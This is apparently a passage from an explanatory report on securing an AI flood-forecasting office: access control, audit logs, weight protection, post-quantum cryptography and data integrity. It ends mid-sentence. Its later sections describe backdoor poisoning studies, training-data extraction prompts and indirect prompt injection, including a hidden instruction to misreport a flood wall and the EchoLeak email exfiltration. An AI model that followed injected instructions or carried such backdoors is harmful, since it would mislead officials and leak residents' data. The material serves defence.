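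The office also has to choose how often the advice in the trial is wrong. If half of it is wrong, officials will quickly learn to distrust all of it, and the office will learn little about a tool that is right nine times in ten. But with realistic error rates, each official sees few errors. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 150 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each official handles 20 cases and the advice is wrong in two, each group needs at least 75 officials. A single district does not have that many, so several would need to share a trial.

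A trial should replicate real working conditions, including deadlines, phone interruptions and information that arrives late. It should include new staff as well as veterans. Allegheny's screeners had learned to read the records before they were given scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after a tool is introduced will do as well.

Finally, the office should measure whether explanations improve officials' decisions. User studies often measure other things, such as trust, which is useful only if the tool is trustworthy. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, cite an earlier review in which questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Paul Lushenko's 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges likewise measured what shaped their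 trust in AI.

Even the share of correct decisions can mislead. Suppose that, as before, evacuation costs 8 million and prevents a loss of 20 million if the flood comes. In 80 of 100 test cases, the model's 0.70 is sound, and rejecting the advice to evacuate gives up the expected gain of 6 million. In the other 20, the gauge is stuck and the true chance is 0.30. Following the advice then wastes an expected 8 − 6 = 2 million. The trial might produce these results:

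| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Sound advice rejected, out of 80 | 4 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 86 |
| Expected loss from errors | 48 million | 60 million |

The explanation halves over-reliance and slightly increases the number of correct decisions, but it makes the district worse off because officials now reject some sound warnings, and those errors cause the largest losses. The office should base this comparison on expected losses rather than on what happened after each storm. An official who evacuates on a well-founded 70% chance that the river will top the wall has decided well, even though the river will stay below the wall on three such nights in ten.

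## Controlling access to the system and its data

A trial of the flood tool uses real records, including the list of residents who cannot walk. Few of the participating officials and engineers have a right to see all of these records. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may see, use or change what.

Authentication establishes who a user is, for instance with a password and a security key, and authorisation determines what that user may do. A clearance is a government's finding, after a background check, that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may still see only what their current task requires. Jack Teixeira, a US Air National Guardsman who posted secret documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, had a top-secret clearance and an account on the right network, but he did not need to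 know most of what he read there.

### What needs protecting

An AI system can hold the same secret in several places.

| Asset | What a reader could learn | In the flood office |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | The facts themselves | The residents' list and the dam's inspection reports |
| Search index | Much of the text of the documents | Passages from those reports |
| Prompts | What officials know, suspect or plan | A question about moving prisoners |
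| Outputs | Conclusions drawn from several sources | An assessment of which flood wall is weakest |
| Model weights | How the model behaves, and some of its training data | The trained flood model |
| Logs | Any of the above | Every question and answer from the night |

Retrieval software often stores each passage in its search index as a long list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of short passages word for word from such numbers. An index of secret reports therefore needs the same protection as the reports, even though its contents look unreadable.

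An office also has to know what data and system components it holds. In its advisory guidance, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that public bodies keep a record of their datasets, models, prompts and connectors, with an owner and a version history.

### Roles, attributes and levels

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. For example, every duty forecaster can read the gauges and run the model, and a forecaster who changes jobs loses those permissions. The method becomes unwieldy when access depends on several things at once. An agency with five jobs, four clearance levels and ten districts could need 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 roles.

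Attribute-based access control applies a rule at each request, using facts about the user, the record and the circumstances. For the residents' list, the rule might be:

allow reading if job = rescue coordinator, and user's district = record's district, and an evacuation order is in force

One rule covers all ten districts, but it fails if the database is wrong, for example if nobody cancels the evacuation order after the storm.

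Zero trust is the principle that being connected to the office network isn't enough to get access. The system checks the user, the device and the permission for each request, so an intruder who gets past the firewall can't simply move from one database to the next. Software needs the same checks. NIST (2026), in an outline of security controls for predictive AI, applies "least privilege" (granting only the access that a task needs) to services and AI agents as well as people, and suggests that training pipelines and monitoring programs each have their own identity. If an assistant instead searches every database through one shared account with broad access, any user who can steer the assistant may be able to read everything that account can.

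Computers that hold several levels of secrets have an older rule, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalised for the US Air Force in 1973. Each person and each file has a label, made up of a level L and a set of subject compartments C. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

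People may read a file only if their label dominates the file's label, so they cannot read above their level. They may write to a file only if the file's label dominates theirs, so they cannot write below their level. The write rule exists mainly because malicious software running under a cleared official's account could otherwise copy a secret into a public file. Neither rule protects against false data, since someone with no clearance may write to a secret file.

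### Why AI strains these rules

A document that combines several sources takes the highest classification level among them and all of their compartments. A trained model combines its whole training set, so if this rule is applied strictly, one top-secret report among a million public ones would make every answer from the model top secret, even the answer to an arithmetic question. An agency that wants to use the model more widely will be tempted to relax the rule and rely on the model not to reveal the top-secret material.

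A model cannot be trusted to protect secrets in its training data. Training adjusts the same weights for every document, so the model has no separate store of secrets that an engineer could lock. Developers can train it to refuse certain requests, but rewording a request may get around the refusal. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages from its training data for about $200, using prompts such as an instruction to repeat one word forever. OpenAI later blocked that method, and current models may resist it, but nobody can prove that no other wording works. NIST's outline repeats the agency's earlier warning that "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract", so an insider who has legitimately read half of a secret report is well placed to get the rest.

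Harmless facts can also combine into a sensitive answer. Suppose a contract notice gives the dates when a dam's backup generator is away for repair, a staff rota lists one technician on Thursday nights, and a weather page predicts a storm for Thursday. An official may be entitled to read all three. An assistant that combines them would reveal the best time to sabotage the dam, even though a check on each document would find nothing wrong. The 2009 US executive order on classified information allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new, but somebody has to notice the combination first. Few people assembled such combinations when the work took an analyst a week, but a language model with a search tool can do it in one reply.

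### Filters, separate models and output checks

For a model that answers from retrieved documents, the basic remedy is to filter by the user's permissions before the search:

1. The system authenticates the user and gets the user's current permissions from the agency's directory, never from the prompt.
2. Each passage in the index has the label and access list of the document it came from.
3. The search covers only passages that this user may read.
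4. The system checks the top results against the original database, in case a permission has changed since it built the index.
5. The model writes its answer from those passages alone, and the answer takes a label that dominates all of theirs.

Security depends on whether restricted documents are excluded before or after the search. If the software searches everything and removes forbidden results afterwards, a user who gets two results instead of five learns that three restricted documents match the question. If the model removes the restricted documents, it has already read them and may use them.

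Filtering works only if the labels are right. Many offices have old folders that everyone can open because nobody restricted them, and a good search tool makes their contents much easier to find. The filter also has to cover conversation memory and stored answers. If the assistant saves its reply to the dam operator and reuses it when the mayor asks the same question, the mayor will see any data in it that the filter should have withheld.

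Document filters can't protect secrets that are already in a model's weights. To protect those, an agency can train a separate model for each level, using only material that all its users may read. The high-level model can also use public data, because copying upwards is allowed. But ten compartments allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets, and no agency will train a model for each. A practical arrangement is to separate models and indexes by level, filter by compartment within each level, and keep restricted documents out of training altogether.

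An output check is a second program that reads the draft answer and blocks it, or sends it to a person, if it seems to contain something the user is not allowed to see. It can catch material from a mislabelled document that a filter would let through, but it is a poor main defence. Suppose it stops 99% of leaks and an insider tries 100 differently worded questions, each of which would produce a leak without the check. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one leak gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A program that searches for secret names also needs a list of them, which could itself be stolen.

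### The mayor, the dam operator and the resident

At 22:30, the mayor, the upstream dam's operator and a member of the public each ask the flood office's AI assistant how bad the flooding will be overnight.

| Source | Resident | Mayor | Dam operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge readings and official warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working forecast of 0.70 and the evacuation costs | No | Yes | Yes |
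| Number of people in each ward who cannot walk | No | Yes | No |
| Names and addresses of those people | No | No | No |
| Gate-release plan and the dam's known weak points | No | No | Yes |

The resident gets the current warning and the safe route out. The mayor gets the 0.70 figure, the threshold of 0.40 and the number of people who need transport, but only the rescue coordinators see the addresses. The operator gets information on how the planned release will affect the river. The mayor and the operator each see something the other isn't allowed to see, so compartments can describe their permissions but a single scale from public to secret can't.

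The forecast is a harder case. If the model used the gate-release plan to calculate the 0.70, the strict rule puts the forecast in the dam compartment. The mayor could not read it, and a public warning based on it would count as writing down. Bell and LaPadula's model makes an exception for "trusted subjects", programs that may write down because somebody has verified what they do. The flood office could trust a small program that releases four fields (the probability, the area, the time and the recommended action) once a forecaster approves them. It should not trust a language model to write the public version from the full file, because free text could include details that nobody approved. Even the four fields may reveal something about the gate-release plan, and an explanation that named the gate release as the main cause would reveal more.

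### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

In several documented cases, people who already had access to government records uploaded them to an outside tool. In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet came from a programme for homeowners after the 2022 floods and contained names, addresses and some health information. When the authority announced the breach in October, it estimated that up to 3,000 people were affected. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US agency that defends civilian government networks, had uploaded unclassified contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. Most staff in CISA's parent department could not open ChatGPT, but the acting head had obtained an exception. The uploads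 triggered automated alarms.

Even a perfect retrieval filter would not have prevented either case. Agencies also need to block unapproved tools, watch for uploads and provide an approved assistant good enough that staff will use it.

Weak controls inside a system can be dangerous. In September 2025 an internal US Army memorandum rated an early version of NGC2, a battlefield command platform from Anduril, Palantir and other companies, as "very high risk". Reuters and Breaking Defense reported that any authorised user could reach all of its applications and data, regardless of clearance or need to know, and that the Army couldn't see what users were doing. The Army said it had since dealt with the problems. The reports mention no leak, but without logs of user activity the Army would have had trouble detecting one.

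In early 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a fault in Copilot, its office assistant, had caused it to summarise emails labelled confidential in users' sent and draft folders, despite policies that should have excluded them. A support page for National Health Service staff in England also mentioned the fault. Microsoft said nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, mailbox permissions limited the damage when the label check failed, which is a good argument for having both controls.

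### Isolated networks and encrypted processing

Some agencies run AI on networks with no connection to the internet. In 2024, according to Bloomberg, Microsoft installed a version of GPT-4 on such a network for US intelligence agencies and kept its weights fixed so that the model could read secret files without learning from them. This avoids the problem of mixed training, but the agencies still have to control which files the model can read when answering each user.

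Isolation keeps outsiders away from the model, but it does not stop insiders such as Teixeira. It also delays updates, because someone has to check each one and carry it to the isolated system. A flood model would be useless if fully isolated, because it needs live readings. The office running it could use a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, to bring in gauge readings. Data would leave only through the approved release program and a separate link.

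If the agency rents computers from a cloud company, encryption can protect the data on disk and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt data to use it. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. The agency decides whether to trust that part through attestation:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
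2. It signs the fingerprint, together with a fresh random number from the agency, using a key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The agency verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it approved.
4. If they match, the agency's key server releases the key that decrypts the data and the model.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is free of faults. It is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between processor and memory, extract secret keys and forge attestations for Intel and AMD chips. Agencies that use confidential computing for secrets therefore still need guarded buildings.

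### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the agency's filters, logs or usage limits. The theft could also expose any government secrets the weights contain. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the kinds of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
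|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

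RAND recommends storing model weights in few places, giving fewer people access to them, and hardening the software through which people use them. It judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5, its highest security level, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

Limits on outgoing data protect large models much better than small ones. A language model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the network limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, stealing the model takes more than 11 days, which gives staff a chance to notice. A flood model the size of GraphCast, with 36.7 million weights at four bytes each, could be stolen in two and a half minutes at the same rate. For a small model, the agency has to rely on controlling who can open the file. GraphCast's original weights are public, so only a version that an agency has retrained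 on its own data would be worth stealing.

### What the audit record contains

The audit record for the mayor's question should include the inputs, model version, output, user and decision. It should also include the time, the permissions the mayor's account had then, the passages the system retrieved and the model's settings. The office should log refusals too. If a user gets 40 refusals in an hour, someone should find out whether the user is probing for a gap in the access controls or is a rescuer with the wrong permissions.

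To stop users from editing the log unnoticed, the office can use a hash chain, in which each entry has a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

H is a function whose result changes completely if any part of its input changes. To hide a change to entry 50, someone would therefore have to recalculate every fingerprint from that entry onward. An administrator with full control could do that, or delete the last ten entries, so the office should send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every few minutes. This reveals later changes to entries already logged, but not entries that were false when recorded.

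The log also collects the office's most sensitive questions and answers, so it needs to be classified at the level of its most secret entry. Most reviewers need only the times, account names and document numbers, which the office can store separately from the text. NCSC-IE recommends immutable access logs and version histories for all data, partly because they help an office return to a known good state after an attack.

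### Emergency access

At 00:50 a rescue coordinator from the neighbouring district arrives to help and asks for the addresses of residents who cannot walk. The rule shown earlier denies the request because the coordinator's district doesn't match the one in the record, and the person who could change the permission isn't answering the phone.

Emergency access, often called "break-glass", lets the coordinator in at once. The coordinator authenticates again and types a reason, and the system opens that one list for a few hours. It also alerts the list's owner and marks the log entry for review. Within a day or two, someone outside the coordinator's chain of command compares the reason with what the coordinator opened. Emergency access should not cover the model's weights, because a rescue never requires copying them, or the dam's controls, because a later review cannot reverse the release of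 water.

The 2009 US order on classified information has a similar exception. In an emergency that threatens life, an agency head or a delegate may disclose classified information to people who aren't eligible to receive it. The implementing rules require the official to disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and to notify the agency that the information came from.

Reviewing emergency access afterward works only if it is rare. A district can investigate each case if there are three a month. If there are 300, the normal permissions are too tight, and reviewers will start approving everything. The office also needs a backup, such as a sealed paper copy of the list, in case the login server fails during the storm. The paper copy is a security risk, but a much smaller risk than being unable to find the residents.

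### Sharing with allies

Governments mark documents with the countries that may receive them. If one report is releasable to the US, Britain and Canada, and another to the US, Britain and Poland, a summary of both is releasable only to the US and Britain. Each added source can only shrink the audience, so a summary of 20 documents may not be releasable to any foreign country, even if its main point came from a document that all the allies could see.

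Disclosure officers traditionally solve this by hand, removing or rewriting passages until the rest can be shared with an ally. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes incompatible networks, conflicting classification rules and staff who track national restrictions in "enormous spreadsheets". It concludes that AI could speed up disclosure, and CSIS notes that Palantir lists "machine-assisted disclosure" among Maven's basic functions. Software can quickly find the relevant restriction and propose a redacted version. A person should still approve the release of anything serious, because a government can send a withheld report an hour later but can't recall one it has sent.

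CSET finds that the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic, and NATO's experience fits that judgement. Security approval can take 18 months on US networks, but NATO's version of Maven got initial approval in six months and full approval in a year. NATO (2026) reports that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. Some allies remain uneasy about depending on American suppliers, and CSET reports that Washington's action against Anthropic increased their unease. A NATO official quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association, says the alliance has "full sovereignty" over its system. An ally could test this claim by asking who holds the encryption keys, where the logs are, and whether the supplier or its government could switch the system off.

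### NIST's control overlays

US agencies already choose their security controls from a large NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. An overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project that had "Securing AI Systems" in its name until October 2026, covers five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
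- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The flood forecast belongs under predictive AI, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines as the analysis of historical data to predict outcomes. NIST has published a detailed outline only for this use case. The January 2026 draft discusses 11 controls and lists nearly 50 more as candidates, including event logging, output filtering and fail-safe procedures. It applies them to software that predicts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants. One control calls for testing whether an attacker could plant data in a model to extract more of its training set. Another extends the review of configuration changes to the data pipeline, because a minor change can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour.

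The project is running late. A 2025 concept paper set a target of early in the fiscal year beginning October 2025 for the first public draft. The January 2026 outline moved the target to the end of June. In May a NIST manager expected the draft in the summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). On 20 October the project's page still listed nothing newer than the outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. Related work has moved faster. In November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December.

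NIST said in 2025 that agencies don't have to use the overlays. In the outline, NIST assumes a system of "moderate" impact, the middle of three federal categories. A system whose failure could kill people normally falls in the high category, so a flood office would need stronger controls than those in the overlay. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

### The encryption underneath

Logins, remote gauges, attestation and links between isolated sites all depend on public-key cryptography, which lets computers agree on secret keys and sign data. A large enough quantum computer would break the older methods. The US National Security Agency (NSA)'s *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes the replacements as algorithms designed to withstand such a computer. The NSA has approved, for national security systems, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, according to slides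 by Stern (2026).

Hale (2026) reports in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that by December 2026, AI companies had told the US government about discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. NSA (2026) called on owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum algorithms. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly asked industry to upgrade quickly but said the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

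Otto links the NSA's call to papers that Anthropic published the same week on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Record reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency treats the two as separate. The papers do not break either standard, but Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. Agencies therefore need to be able to replace the new algorithms as well as the old ones.

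The urgency for a particular network depends on how long its secrets must last. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that an organisation is already late if

x + y > z

where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the migration will take, and z is how many years remain before someone can break the present encryption. An informant's name may need protection for 30 years. If the migration takes four years and the encryption lasts ten, then 34 is far more than 10, and an adversary who records the traffic now can read the name later. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, the NSA warns in DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*. A flood forecast needs secrecy for a few hours at most, so for the forecast alone the office is in time. The December findings make z harder to estimate, because someone may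 break the present encryption without waiting for a large quantum computer.

The NSA's advisory tells organisations to list their public-key algorithms, move web connections to the current version of the TLS protocol with approved settings, and identify equipment they can't update. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The earlier target for completing the switch on those systems was 2035, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography*. For other federal agencies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June order sets deadlines of 2030 or 2031 for high-value systems, depending on their use.

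A flood office is unlikely to run a national security system, so the January rule probably won't bind it, but it has a reason to follow the rule anyway. Suppose it buys river gauges this winter that will last 15 years and can verify only one kind of signature. If attackers learn to forge that signature in the fifth year, they could send the gauges false software updates for the remaining ten, and the office could stop them only by disconnecting or replacing the gauges.

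## Protecting the advice from tampering and stale data

An attacker who sends malicious software to a river gauge can change the flood office's advice without reading any of the office's files. Keeping those files confidential would not stop this, so the system needs separate safeguards for integrity.

Suppose somebody jams the gauge's radio link during the storm, and the flood model keeps running without its reading. The forecast then falls from 0.70 to 0.30, below the 0.40 threshold, and the advice changes to "stay". Encrypting the link wouldn't prevent this, since the attacker can block the signal without reading it, and the access log wouldn't reveal it, since the attacker didn't log in.

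The explanation on the screen still looks orderly. It starts from the average of 0.10 and adds 0.20 for tonight's rain to get 0.30, which matches what the model did. The official would notice the problem only if the display also listed the missing inputs.

### Where a change can enter

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to damage availability, integrity or confidentiality ("privacy" in the taxonomy) or, for generative AI, to get round restrictions on harmful use. It also classifies them by what the attacker controls, so an office can see where to look.

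| Entry point | What an attacker could change at the flood office | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records of past floods, so that the model learns to expect dry streets after heavy rain | Data poisoning |
| Live feeds | Tonight's rainfall figures, by small amounts chosen to exploit a weakness in the model | Evasion |
| Retrieved documents | An engineer's report, by adding instructions for the AI assistant | Indirect prompt injection |
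| Model updates | The weights of the new version | Model poisoning |
| Suppliers | A dataset, model or plug-in that the office buys | Supply-chain attack |

The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data, but not radio jamming, which falls under ordinary cybersecurity. A flood office should probably worry about jamming first, because an attacker can do it without knowing anything about the model.

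Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning methods have no comparable proofs. Developers mostly adopt a defence because it seems to work, and a new attack may defeat it.

### The 250-document experiment

Language models learn from text that anyone can post on the web, so an attacker can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

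Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the team used proportionally more text to train the larger ones. They added 100, 250 or 500 training documents in which a trigger phrase came before random words, then checked whether the trigger made each model write gibberish.

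The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, so the result provides little evidence about subtler harms. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor persists through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

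Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for three small models, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a program of the attacker's choice. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, and the two smaller models on 51.9% and 13.1%. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard ability tests and the clean one 58.3%, so these tests did not reveal the backdoor.

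In that experiment, 0.1% of the text meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor, though a rare success can be enough for an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors in predictive AI as needing control of both the training data and the later inputs. Here the trigger was an ordinary file path that the user's own request supplied, so the attacker didn't need to control the later inputs.

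Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. But inspecting the data doesn't always work. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target, but other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it.

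Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that filter or rewrite fine-tuning data, and none reliably stopped poisoned data from biasing the model. These included having another model paraphrase every answer and giving the filtering model a full description of the attack. Audits of the finished models sometimes found the bias. In the main tests every training example was poisoned, and the effect depended more on the percentage of examples that were poisoned than on their number. The main danger is therefore a supplier who provides most of an agency's fine-tuning data, since a stranger with a few web pages could not easily do the same.

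### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

An attacker who can't reach the training data may still be able to use prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a document sent to the office. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the underlying weakness is that these models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A person knows that a sentence in a contractor's report isn't an order from a supervisor, but the model receives both as text in its prompt.

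For example, a report on the flood wall might contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, for the assistant to call the wall sound and leave out a crack. The official would get a fluent summary that cites a real report.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that an outsider could also use injection to steal data. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain that the attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files and follow the instructions hidden in the email. Its answer could then leak confidential details from the organisation without the employee clicking anything. The email could also instruct Copilot not to mention the email.

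Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public in June. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's network monitoring could have missed it.

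A filter based on the user's permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the files. The attacker breached confidentiality by first changing what Copilot did.

### How often injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 of these attacks on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

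Contestants could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real attacker would usually do worse on a single attempt, but they can send many emails. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, about 140 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

The models in that competition are no longer the latest, so a buyer should ask for results on the model version it will use. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, had repeated it several times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with different tasks and a mix of older and newer models, a judging model counted 19.6% of injection attempts as successful. Injections also disrupted the user's own task, lowering GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 77.5% to 62.6%.

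### Keeping instructions apart from outside text

Developers can put markers around outside text and train a model to ignore any instructions between them. This helps, but contestants in the 13-model competition also beat SecAlign, a model Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current defences don't give full protection, and suggest designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

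One such design uses two models. The first reads the contractor's report, has access to nothing else, and can only fill in a form with the wall's condition (sound, damaged or unknown), the inspection date and a page number. The second can search the office's files but receives only the completed form. An instruction hidden in the report could still make the first model wrongly record the wall as sound, but it couldn't make the second model look up the list of residents. However, the form leaves out anything its designer didn't expect, such as a warning about a blocked drain.

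Applying least privilege to the assistant also limits the damage. An assistant that reads outside email does not need to contact outside addresses while confidential files are open. Hu and colleagues recommend similar limits for agents, and recommend that a person confirm high-risk commands before they run.

These limits prevent theft and sabotage better than they prevent bad advice, because writing a false summary requires no special access. Someone still has to open the report in a viewer that shows hidden text before acting on a claim that could decide the evacuation.

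### Signed provenance

A provenance record is useful against tampering only if an attacker can't rewrite it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency issued with American and allied partners, recommends digital signatures and a log that accepts only new entries. For the gauge, this could work as follows:

1. The gauge puts its reading, the time and a running number into one message.
2. It signs the message with a secret key that no other device has.
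3. The office verifies the signature and rejects any running number that it has already received.
4. The log stores the message. Anyone who corrects a reading adds a new signed entry and leaves the old one in place.

The running number stops an attacker from recording a genuine reading of 1.2 metres on a dry day and resending it during the storm. It also reveals gaps. If message 4,815 follows message 4,812, two are missing. Jamming may block all further messages, so the office also needs an alarm for overdue readings.

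A valid signature shows who sent the data and that nobody altered them on the way, but not that they are true. A gauge that is stuck, or that somebody has lifted out of the water, will keep signing the same wrong level.

Signatures and fingerprints also protect training data. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the content there. According to the NSA guidance, buying enough addresses to poison one such dataset can cost as little as $60. If the dataset's publisher recorded a fingerprint of each original file, anyone who downloads the files can detect a replacement. This check doesn't work for pages collected directly from the web, because they have no approved original to compare with.

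The guidance also advises buyers to require suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. This is a weak promise because it doesn't cover compromised data that nobody has discovered. Similarly, a signature on a model file proves that the supplier's version arrived intact, but that version may already contain a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived the buyer's own fine-tuning.

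Before it accepts an update, the flood office can run a few hundred stored cases through the old and new versions of a model and ask the supplier about any large differences. This test will find many accidental faults, but it will miss a backdoor if none of the stored cases contains the trigger. The office should also keep the old version in case it has to go back to it.

### Second sources and anomaly checks

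A second source can reveal false data that carry a valid signature. Suppose three gauges near the town read 4.1, 4.0 and 1.2 metres, and somebody has tampered with the third. The average is 3.1 metres, almost a metre too low, but the median is 4.0. The median of three readings stays between the two accurate ones, whatever the third is.

This protection fails if the attacker controls two gauges. One attack may compromise all three gauges if their software comes from the same supplier, so the office gains more from a different kind of evidence, such as a camera on the bridge. The NSA guidance applies the same idea to text and images from the web, suggesting that developers trust an item only if it appears on many separate sites.

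An anomaly check flags data that look unusual. According to the guidance, slow changes are more likely to come from data drift, in which conditions move away from those in the training data, and abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attack. This distinction is reasonable for sorting alarms but is a poor basis for rejecting data. An attacker who lowers a water-level reading by two centimetres an hour can take almost half a metre off it in a day, and software that discards sudden rises would also discard accurate readings from a flash flood.

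False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. If 20 gauges report every 15 minutes and the check wrongly flags 1% of readings, staff will get about 19 false alarms a day and may stop investigating them. When an alarm occurs, someone should therefore quickly compare the suspicious reading with another source, and the software should keep the reading until they have done so.

### Stale data

A river gauge reading of 4.1 metres from 21:00 is accurate for that time. If the screen presents it at midnight as the current level, the official may make the same mistake as if an attacker had changed it. The reading's signature is still valid, and a steady level triggers no alarm. Targeting data can also go out of date, as intelligence reportedly had before the strike at Minab.

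Software should calculate the age of data from when it was observed. A feed that runs three hours late may stamp each reading with its arrival time, which makes old data look new.

An expiry date sets the time after which nobody should rely on an item without checking it again. For a quantity that changes gradually, a simple rule is:

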